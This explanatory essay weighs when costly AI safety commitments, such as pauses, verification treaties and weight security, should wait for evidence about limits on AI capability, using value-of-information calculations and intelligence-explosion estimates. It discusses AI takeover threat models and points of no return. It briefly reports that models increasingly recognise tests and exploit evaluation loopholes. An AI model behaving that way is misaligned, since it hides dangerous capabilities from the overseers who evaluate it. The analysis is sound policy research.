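# How long AI safety commitments should wait for evidence about the limits of AI capability

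## What a limit on AI capability is and why the timing of commitments depends on it

Some safeguards against advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take years to build, and some are hard to undo once a government or company has adopted them. An international system for checking who trains which AI models would be both slow to build and hard to undo. How badly the world needs such a system depends partly on how far AI can surpass the abilities of the best humans, which nobody knows yet. If AI can surpass them only slightly, existing institutions may well cope, and years of expensive preparation will have achieved little. But a government that starts late may not get another chance if AI can go far beyond them. Anyone considering a costly safeguard therefore has to choose between starting now and waiting until that limit is clearer.

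This is a practical choice in 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its June post *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. People would have to set up agreements and ways to check them before anyone could use that option. In one of the three futures the post describes, AI progress stalls without a pause, which would make the option much less valuable. A safeguard like this, which is hard to reverse or slow to build, is a *commitment*. Its *lead time* is the time from the decision to build it until it works.

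### Three meanings of "ceiling"

A *capability ceiling* is the level beyond which AI ability stops rising, or stops giving further advantage. *Headroom* is the distance from the best human level to the ceiling. People use "ceiling" for three different limits, and evidence about one can be useless for assessing another.

Physics and the theory of computation set the outermost limit. On any ordinary computer, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates that this limit allows chips at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetic operation, that is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips today manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a gain of about three million times, or six and a half orders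 of magnitude (factors of ten). Reversible computing, a design that avoids erasing information, might go further still. These limits are not much help in planning the next ten years because, as Forethought concedes, progress could slow long before it reaches any of them.

Present methods may stall well below the ceiling. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons, although physics permits faster flight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this history to illustrate a scenario, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls before 2030. The stall could come from diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a drop in investment, or a lack of new algorithms. Some of these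 causes have nothing to do with intelligence. If investment fell, measured capability might flatten just as it would if the methods had reached their limit, and it could rise again when investment returned. A flattening in measured capability, whatever its cause, is a *plateau*, and finding one establishes less than finding a ceiling. Anthropic describes a similar stall, in which research judgement turns out not to come from scale and the field needs a new idea to replace the transformer, the neural-network design behind all current frontier models. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet departed from its trend, though much of that evidence is its own internal data.

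Extra ability can also stop improving results. No one, however clever, can predict a fair coin better than half the time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that many real tasks also have a large "irreducible error", so even a far more intelligent system could not do much better than people. According to the summary in BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they also hold that power, rather than intelligence, is what matters for risk. The reply *AI is not normal technology* treats their claims about forecasting and persuasion as predictions that experience can refute, which seems right. The limit set by irreducible error differs from task to task and applies only to the quality of each judgement, so a system that has reached it can still work faster than people and run in many copies at once.

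Which limit on AI capability matters depends on the commitment being considered. For a pause in training, it is the limit of present methods, because a year's pause holds back a great deal when progress is rapid but almost nothing during a stall. That limit also matters for a statute if legislators write today's methods into it. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic progress is at the top of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. A law that applied only above a fixed amount of training computation would then miss models as capable as those it was written for.

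An international verification system would have to last for decades, and a stall in present methods would only postpone the need for it. The physical limit on capability is therefore relevant. So is any limit on the advantage that capability brings, because a state would have little reason to cheat if more capability gave it no more power.

Commitments to secure existing models depend least on any limit to AI capability. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stay at today's level. It cites the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, in which the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. Anyone who stole such a model would have a dangerous tool, even if no better model were ever built.

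### How long a commitment takes and how hard it is to undo

How much harm waiting or haste can do depends on a commitment's lead time and how hard it is to reverse. These two properties vary independently enough to give four cases.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick to start** | One company's pause in training | A statute |
| **Slow to build** | Security for model weights | An international verification system |

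A single company can stop a training run at short notice and restart it later. It loses time, money and perhaps its competitive position, but the decision has few other lasting effects. A pause that binds everyone requires much more coordination. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's conditions for one: several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. A joint pause therefore cannot begin before the verification system works. People who call a pause a quick measure to keep in reserve are usually thinking of a single company, although the pause that people call effective is usually the joint one.

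Passing a statute is quick only by comparison, though a legislature can do it within a session if it has the votes. Repealing it requires getting the votes again, after regulators have hired staff and companies have arranged their work around the rules.

Weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Protecting them against a determined state is slow because it means changing hardware, networks and the way staff work. If the protection proves needless, the company can relax it and has lost mainly money, whereas the harm from a theft is permanent. Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, and the same is true once the weights are stolen.

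Timing is hardest to decide for the verification system, which needs treaties, inspectors and technical means of detection. Its value depends on many governments joining, and a government that relies on it for security cannot easily leave. Committing to it too early or too late would be a serious mistake, so knowing the limit on AI capability in advance would be most useful here.

### The point of no return

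Timing is urgent because those who start late cannot always catch up. The *point of no return* is the time after which action can no longer prevent the bad outcome. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that planners should treat this date as their deadline, which may come years before the outcome.

Kokotajlo gives three examples in which AI has not yet taken control but it is already too late. In the first, a company has confined a superhuman system, nobody knows how to make such a system pursue human goals, and rivals are about to build their own, leaving no time to persuade them otherwise. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk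 seriously.

Only the example of the confined system requires AI far above human level. The other two could happen even if the limit on capability is low, or at least well before AI approached a high one. Learning that the limit is low would therefore lower the stakes of waiting, but some deadlines would remain.

If a measure has a lead time of *L* years and the point of no return is *T* years away, work on the measure must start within *T − L* years. Evidence that arrives after *S* years is therefore early enough to act on only if *S + L* is no greater than *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that *T* is eight. A verification system that takes six years to build must be started within two years, while a company that can pause within a week can wait nearly all eight. Evidence that arrives in year four could still inform the decision to pause, but it would be too late to start building the verification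 system.

Real deadlines are less sharp than *T* suggests. Kokotajlo himself allows that influence over the future may decline gradually over several years. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still switch AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One participant objects that political will can return, so its absence hardly marks a point of no return. That is a fair objection to a fixed date, but it weakens the underlying worry less, because a planner who counts on political will returning in time is taking a risk that grows as the economy depends more on AI.

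### The dilemmas of acting early and acting late

The problem of when to act applies to technology in general. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that researchers cite this passage far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma as a tension between the social conditions that favour knowledge and those that favour control. On this account, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build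 political support. A government needs time to develop these, so it cannot exercise control as soon as it learns of the harms.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he identified technologies that are expensive to correct by their long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. When the cost of a correction can't be known in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs. He also warned against building "just in case". Energy planners who feared shortages above all else made generous forecasts of demand and built large power stations to match. Consumers then used the extra supply, which made the forecasts look right.

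That advice is a reason to avoid large safety commitments as much as large power stations. An international verification system would have at least some of the features on Collingridge's list, so a strict follower of his would be reluctant to build it. But trial and error works only where people can find and repair an error before the damage is final. If there is a point of no return, that condition fails. Waiting then also closes options, so the advice to stay flexible supports both delaying commitments and making them early.

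The *evidence dilemma* is Bengio and colleagues' version of Collingridge's dilemma for policymakers. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, while the evidence dilemma also covers the entrenchment of bad rules.

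The 2026 edition gives reason to think that evidence will keep arriving slowly. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Researchers also cannot reliably predict at what point adding computing power and data will bring smaller gains. The OECD treats four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, ranging from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they call planning for several scenarios essential.

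Narayanan and Kapoor would rather wait, at least with the heavier measures. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarizes their position as the view that anything done today to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected. They object to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but leave room for laws against the present harms of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the opposite view in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He expects the uncertainty over when AI will transform the world to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Ord is writing about dates rather than limits on capability, and those limits won't necessarily stay unknown for as long. The two sides disagree partly about how much proof a government should require, and partly about the factual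 questions of how soon good evidence can come and how quickly anyone could act on it.

### The four quantities that decide the matter

The case for waiting depends on four quantities, which decision theorists combine into a single figure called the value of information. The first is the stakes, meaning how much is lost if a necessary safeguard is missing compared with how much is wasted if an unnecessary one exists. The second is the quality of the signal. A *signal* is an observation that shifts the probabilities between a *high-ceiling world*, where AI can go far beyond humans, and a *low-ceiling world*, where it can go only a little beyond them. A good signal rarely misleads, whereas a plateau caused by nervous investors would mislead badly. The third and fourth are the wait until the signal arrives and the lead time the safeguard needs to take effect, which together must be shorter than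 the time left before the point of no return. Ord gives a small example of how a long lead time reduces a project's value. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to take effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no such deadline.

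## How to calculate what learning the limit is worth

Evidence about the limit on AI capability is valuable to a planner only if it could change the planner's decision. A government that would build an international verification system regardless of the evidence gains nothing by waiting for more. If the evidence might change the decision, its value is the average improvement in the decision's outcome, which decision theorists have had a standard way to calculate since the 1960s.

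### The formulas and their origin

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a theoretical study of decision-making, traces the idea at least as far back as David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much each reduced the expected loss from a decision. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out the mathematics for decisions where an experiment can supply more information before anyone has to act. Ronald Howard gave a short example in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

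Howard's example is a company that bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. It thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, so uncertainty alone can't explain the difference. A company that knows the lowest rival bid can go just below it and win, while knowing its own cost only helps it adjust its bid to that cost.

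Howard pointed out that the amount worth paying a hypothetical clairvoyant is an upper bound on the amount worth paying for any study, since no study can do more than remove all the uncertainty.

Howard's company maximizes profit, whereas safety planners usually try to minimize loss. In terms of losses, the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

EVPI = minₐ E[loss(*a*, *w*)] − E[minₐ loss(*a*, *w*)]

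Here *a* is an act, *w* is the true state of the world, E is an average weighted by probability, and minₐ is the smallest value that any act can achieve. The first term is the expected loss of a planner who has to choose an act without knowing *w*. The second is the expected loss of a planner who learns *w* first and then chooses the best act for it.

Most evidence only shifts the probabilities. If *s* is the reading of an imperfect signal, the expected value of imperfect information (EVII) is

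EVII = minₐ E[loss(*a*, *w*)] − E[minₐ E[loss(*a*, *w*) | *s*]]

For each reading, the planner now uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the worlds, then picks the best act. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) subtracts the cost of each measurement from this value to decide which measurements an engineer should pay for. Evidence about AI's limits is unusual in that companies and researchers produce much of it anyway, so the main drawback for a government is the delay.

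Both formulas assume that the planner makes the best possible use of the evidence. For a planner who misreads or ignores it, the value defined in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is only an upper bound.

### An example with two worlds

Suppose a planner must decide whether to build a safeguard, and the probability of the high-ceiling world is 0.4. The table gives illustrative losses, in arbitrary units, for each combination of act and world.

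| | High-ceiling world (probability 0.4) | Low-ceiling world (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 50 | 20 |
| **Do not build** | 100 | 0 |

Building the safeguard adds 20 units of loss in either world. In the high-ceiling world, it also reduces the harm from 100 to 30, so the total loss is 50.

Without further information, building has an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32. Not building has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the planner should build. A planner with perfect information would build only in the high-ceiling world and have an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20. Perfect information is therefore worth 32 − 20 = 12.

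Now suppose the planner can get only an imperfect signal. The signal reads "high" 80% of the time when the ceiling is high, and "low" 70% of the time when the ceiling is low. Half of all readings will be "high", because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

After a high reading, the probability of the high-ceiling world rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the planner builds, with an expected loss of 39.2. After a low reading, the probability falls to 0.16, and the planner does not build, because building has an expected loss of 24.8 and not building has one of 16. The average of the two expected losses, 39.2 and 16, is 27.6, so the signal is worth 32 − 27.6 = 4.4, a little over a third of the value of perfect information.

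The 4.4 is the expected gain from following the signal instead of building now. A high reading changes nothing, since the planner builds either way. A correct low reading has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and avoids the loss of 20 units on a needless safeguard. A false low reading has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and leaves the world without a safeguard it needed, a loss of 50 units. The net gain is 0.42 × 20 − 0.08 × 50 = 4.4.

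So a signal can be worth having on average and still do serious harm in a particular case. In the bidding example from Howard's second paper, *Value of Information Lotteries* (1967), the company gains on average from learning its own cost, but the knowledge makes no difference with probability 19/32 and leaves the company worse off with probability 7/32. Howard thought few decision-makers would be content to judge a venture by its average return alone. They are even less likely to be content with that when the bad case is a catastrophe, and a planner who gives the catastrophe extra weight will value the signal at less than 4.4.

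The value of learning the limit also depends on how probable the planner already thinks a high ceiling is. Building is the better choice whenever that probability is above 2/7, or about 29%. Perfect information is worth most at 2/7, because the planner then has no reason to prefer either act. The imperfect signal is worth something only if the prior probability is between about 13% and 58%. Above that range the planner would build even after a low reading, and below it the planner would not build even after a high one. Two people can therefore agree that this signal isn't worth waiting for, even if one is confident the ceiling is high and wants to build now, while the other is confident it is low and doesn't want to build at all.

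### What lateness costs

The calculation so far has assumed that waiting is free. Under a broad range of conditions, someone who can get free information before acting should expect to do at least as well by getting it. Philosophers know one version of this result as Good's theorem. *The Value of Knowledge*, a philosophical article on the theorem, states one of its assumptions: the acts available after getting the information are equivalent to those available before. When a safeguard takes a long time to build, starting later may not be equivalent to starting now.

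Let *q* be the probability that, in the high-ceiling world, a safeguard started today would be ready in time but one started after the signal would be too late.

A late safeguard loses the 50 units that building would have saved. The planner who waits for the imperfect signal suffers this loss only if the ceiling is high and the signal detects it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. (If the signal misses the high ceiling, the planner never builds, and the value of 4.4 already includes the damage.) The expected loss from lateness is 0.32 × 50 × *q*, or 16*q*. Waiting for the signal is worthwhile only if 16*q* is less than 4.4, so *q* must be below 0.275.

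With a perfect signal, the planner would build in every high-ceiling world, so the expected loss from lateness would be 0.4 × 50 × *q*, or 20*q*. Perfect information is worth 12, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.6. In general, the break-even value of *q* is the expected waste from building needlessly divided by the expected saving from building in time.

Both figures assume, in favor of waiting, that the planner notices when it is too late and doesn't spend the 20 units. A government might well finish a verification system that no longer worked. If it did, the loss from being late would be 70 units instead of 50, and the break-even chances would fall to about 0.20 for the imperfect signal and 0.43 for the perfect one. But a planner can also reduce *q* without spending all 20 units, by starting the slowest parts of the safeguard while waiting.

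Only someone who would otherwise build now gives anything up by waiting for evidence. A planner who puts the probability of a high ceiling at 0.2 would not build today on the evidence available, and so loses nothing by waiting, although late evidence is still less useful to this planner than prompt evidence. People who disagree about the ceiling can therefore disagree about how urgent the decision is, even if they agree on every date.

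Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, distinguished delayed from prompt perfect information. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a doctoral dissertation from Howard's research programme at Stanford, examined how information loses value as it ages. Information about a physical limit on capability would not lose value this way, because the limit is fixed, but information about the limit of present methods could if someone found a better method soon after the planner had decided against building.

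Information can also do harm when people react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee fails when a decision-maker's actions change the probabilities of the states themselves, as can happen in games between rivals. Many companies and governments compete to develop AI. If a government announced it would regulate only after proof of a high ceiling, companies might rush to advance as far as they could before the proof arrived. Good evidence of a high ceiling might also persuade governments that the race was worth winning, while evidence of a low one might make them less eager to compete. The two-world example leaves out these reactions, which could make waiting better or worse than it appears.

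### Why higher stakes can make a signal worthless

Higher stakes do not necessarily make information more valuable. Suppose the harms in the high-ceiling world are ten times as large, so that the loss there is 1,000 without the safeguard and 300 with it, and the cost of building, which is added to the loss, is still 20. The expected loss is 0.4 × 320 + 0.6 × 20 = 140 from building now and 400 from not building.

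The signal is as accurate as before, and a low reading still reduces the probability of a high ceiling to 0.16. But a 16% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 160, while building has an expected loss of 0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 20 = 68. The planner should now build after a low reading as well as after a high one. Since no reading would change the decision, the signal is worth nothing. A planner who refrained from building after every low reading would lose 46 units more on average than one who ignored the signal.

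Perfect information is still worth 12 units. For a planner who would otherwise build the safeguard, its only use is to prevent a needless one, and the probability of losing 20 units that way is still 0.6. The lecture notes *The value of information* give the general rule that perfect information is worth the expected opportunity loss of the best available act. An act's opportunity loss is how far it falls short of the best act for the world that turns out to be real. Building is already the best act in the high-ceiling world, so its opportunity loss there is zero, however bad that world is.

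The table compares the two versions of the example. A signal's miss rate is the share of high ceilings for which it gives a low reading. The table's limit on the miss rate assumes that the signal still gives a low reading for 70% of low ceilings.

| | Original harms | Harms ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from building now | 32 | 140 |
| Expected loss from not building | 40 | 400 |
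| Value of perfect information | 12 | 12 |
| Value of the imperfect signal | 4.4 | 0 |
| Miss rate at which the signal becomes worthless | 42% | about 3% |
| Chance of lateness at which waiting for perfect information stops paying | 0.6 | about 0.044 |

When the stakes are higher, it takes stronger evidence to justify not building. With the original harms, the signal could miss two in five high ceilings and still be useful, but with the larger harms it can miss no more than about one in thirty. Delay is also much harder to justify, because even a flawless answer isn't worth waiting for if the wait brings a 5% chance of being too late.

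These results assume that the cost of building stays at 20 while the harms grow. If that cost also rose tenfold, every loss in the example would be ten times as large, the signal would be worth 44, and the break-even chances of lateness would be the same as at first. Whether to wait therefore depends on the ratio of the harm to the cost of the safeguard. Someone who thinks a long pause in AI development would forgo enormous benefits can accept that AI might be catastrophic and still find an imperfect signal worth waiting for.

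People disagree in this way about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of frontier models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, and that most new forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan. She thinks a plan that has to change with every small revision to the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. In the terms of the example, she believes that every plausible reading of the evidence leads to the same act.

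A commenter, tlevin, replied by listing decisions that better forecasts would change, including which US politicians campaigners should try to influence, when philanthropists should spend their money, and whether a young researcher has time for graduate school. Another commenter, calebp, thought that forecasts matter even to a campaign for a pause, because it has to decide how quickly to use up its staff and funds.

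These replies show that the same forecast can be useless for one decision and useful for another, because different decisions depend on different probabilities. They don't refute Elmore's view that the case for a pause is already strong enough. But her argument works only if a needless pause would do much less harm than a pause might prevent, and people who reject the pause often dispute this.

### Calculations for AI safety

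*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) calculates how much a funder of AI safety work would gain from knowing better when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. This value-of-information calculation extends the model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

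In this model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, meaning the ability to get safety ideas put into practice. A spending schedule's score is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time. Cook calculated the best schedule for each of two forecasts, one with a median AGI arrival date of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. He then worked out how each schedule would do if the other forecast were right.

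| | Score with the wrong schedule | Score with the right schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines are right** | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| **Medium timelines are right** | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

The larger gain goes to a funder who was wrongly convinced that AGI was close, because such a funder spends money early that could have grown before it was needed. Cook's opening summary reverses the two directions, giving 40% for a move from medium to short timelines and 20% for a move from short to medium. The worked values in the table and Cook's own discussion of the results suggest the opposite pattern. A second version of the model, which tracks the community's capacity to do useful work instead of its capital, also shows this opposite pattern, with gains of 18% for moving to short timelines and 45% for moving to medium ones.

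Cook found little or no gain when the probability the funder gave to short timelines changed by less than 10%, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%. This is to be expected when a decision can change by degrees. A slightly wrong schedule is almost as good as the best one, because the loss from a small error is much smaller than the error itself. But a small shift in probability can reverse a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a verification system, only if the planner is already close to the threshold.

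Cook's percentages are the gains from corrections that turn out to be right. Before looking at the evidence, a funder should expect a smaller gain, especially if they are almost sure of one forecast, because the evidence may confirm it. His figures still give an upper bound on the value of perfect information. If the two forecasts are equally likely, a funder who follows the medium-timelines schedule scores 0.175 on average, while one who always has the right schedule scores 0.1925. Perfect information would therefore raise the score by at most 10%, and by less if a compromise schedule does better than the medium one. For a funder who is 90% confident in medium timelines, the bound falls to about 2%.

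Even these bounds depend on a model whose parameters Cook described as his best guesses. A commenter on the underlying spending model thought it contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. The forecasts are also out of date, since the one with short timelines gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2025. And the model is about when AGI will arrive, not how far AI can eventually exceed human ability. Only the method carries over to capability limits, along with perhaps the finding that a flexible budget gains little from small improvements in a forecast.

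Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good efforts to prevent an AI takeover would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two contributors separately estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if no takeover happened. One estimated that it would be 1.29 times as good in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and the other estimated 1.54 times. If those two scenarios were equally likely, someone working to prevent a takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if the work could reduce the risk at least 1.29 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one, or 1.54 times as much on the second estimate.

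The contributors said they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so the ratios deserve little trust. The calculation also puts no value on learning which scenario is true. It does reveal a factor missing from the two-world example. Preventing a catastrophe may be worth more in one world than in the other, because the future it protects may be better. If highly capable AI would make a good future much better, then 50 units is too low a value for what the safeguard saves in the high-ceiling world, and correcting it moves the example towards the version in which the imperfect signal is worthless.

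Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify the most informative questions about AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters to find events that would change their minds about the risk. Eight forecasters then estimated how far the answer to each question would shift their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions due to be answered in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is a promising way to look for signals, although the group was small and its members were judging how they would react. The measure also doesn't account for whether an answer would change a decision. In the two-world example, the signal moves the probability of a high ceiling from 0.4 to either 0.64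 or 0.16, which makes it quite informative by this standard, but with the larger harms it would not change what the planner does.

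## Estimates of how far AI could improve beyond human level

The worked example used a 0.4 probability of a high ceiling only to illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured how far AI could improve beyond human ability, and published estimates span very wide ranges. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Houlden, estimates that once AI can do all AI research by itself, AI software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range whose top is ten billion times its bottom.

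### A model of AI improving its own software

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person and 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold. They also assume that the company's computing power stays fixed after that, so only software can improve, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that drives AI progress apart from computing power. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software further.

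The returns to research, *r*, determine whether this loop speeds up or dies away. *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows if *r* is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of *r* on a measurement by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because experiments will no longer get more computing power each year, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger machines on which to find easy gains. Finally, they lower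 it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before AI takes over the research. Each adjustment involves some judgement, and together they take the figure to almost three times the measured value and then back below it. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

In the model, each doubling of software takes a different time from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

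Here *p* measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, with a median of 0.3. To represent the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden choose how many doublings remain before software reaches its limit. After each doubling they subtract the same small amount from *r*, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit and progress stops.

Under this rule, progress begins to slow long before software reaches the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. By then, with the other inputs at their medians, the pace of progress has risen by only about a third. Most of the speedup comes when the AI researchers start work, which Davidson and Houlden expect to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

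### Where the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from

Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes the brain about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸. If the trained AI gets as much out of each operation as a human expert does, its training is 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficient than a person's. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

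The rest of the estimate concerns how far an ideal learner could surpass a human one. The table gives their list of possible gains.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data than one lifetime supplies | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
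| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Davidson and Houlden estimate the gain from more data by comparing the brain with language models. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years. Research has found that language models make the best use of computing power when trained on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the model. If the same rule held for brains, a model could match one with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less training computation. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule.

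The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extreme and suspected some double counting, so they reduced it to 10 orders of magnitude. This judgement lowers the upper figure by a factor of 10,000, which is as large as their central estimate of the gap between AI and human learning.

### What the model predicts

The effective computing power used to train AI, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input from its range, and put the chance of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. With every input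 at its median, the formula gives three years of progress in seven or eight months.

Uncertainty about the ceiling matters much more for the ten-year result than for the three-year one. Every ceiling in the range leaves room for three years of progress, but 40% of the range lies below ten years' worth. In runs with those lower ceilings, ten years of progress is impossible however fast the AI researchers work. Someone worried about a sudden jump to moderately superhuman AI can therefore largely ignore the dispute over the ceiling, at least within this range, but it matters to someone worried about a much larger jump.

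Even the lowest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range, a million-fold gain (six orders of magnitude) in effective computing power, is far above human ability. They cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a gain might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also more capable. They suggest that each would then surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. Their model therefore contains no low-ceiling world of the kind in the worked example. Such a world would exist only if AI progress stalled before AI could do all AI research, greater efficiency stopped producing greater ability, or greater ability stopped giving an advantage.

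### Room for better chips and more energy

The limits on hardware are further away still. Landauer's limit leaves room for energy efficiency to improve by six and a half orders of magnitude. Forethought's note on physical limits estimates that present chip technology will provide only about two of these. The rest would need new kinds of chip.

Companies could also make more chips and use more energy to run them. AI chips now consume 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and the note suggests that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase in the energy used for AI, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's whole output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

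The note estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. This figure is close to the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range and is partly taken from their work. Better chip technology would raise the total to about 18 orders of magnitude. Producing more chips would raise it further, to about 23 using energy captured on Earth or 32 using the sun's whole output.

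Nearly every disputed forecast falls below these bounds, including many in which AI stalls soon after passing the best humans. The bounds also don't indicate how much more capable the extra computing power will make AI.

### The dispute over the evidence

When Davidson presented the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that it contained no evidence about the limits on how large the explosion could be. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physics hardly rules out the larger figures. He also worried that the formal model would lead casual readers to overestimate how much was known.

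Davidson replied that the paper did contain evidence, and he listed five kinds. Returns to research might already be below 1 when AI takes it over, so the explosion could fade early. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would be more than many technologies have ever achieved and comparable to the whole improvement in computing hardware. The gap between AI and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller. Some of the gains, such as the one from more data, come with reasoning that readers can check. The others are guesses, but they came from people with relevant expertise, who might have found no large gains beyond the brain and instead found several.

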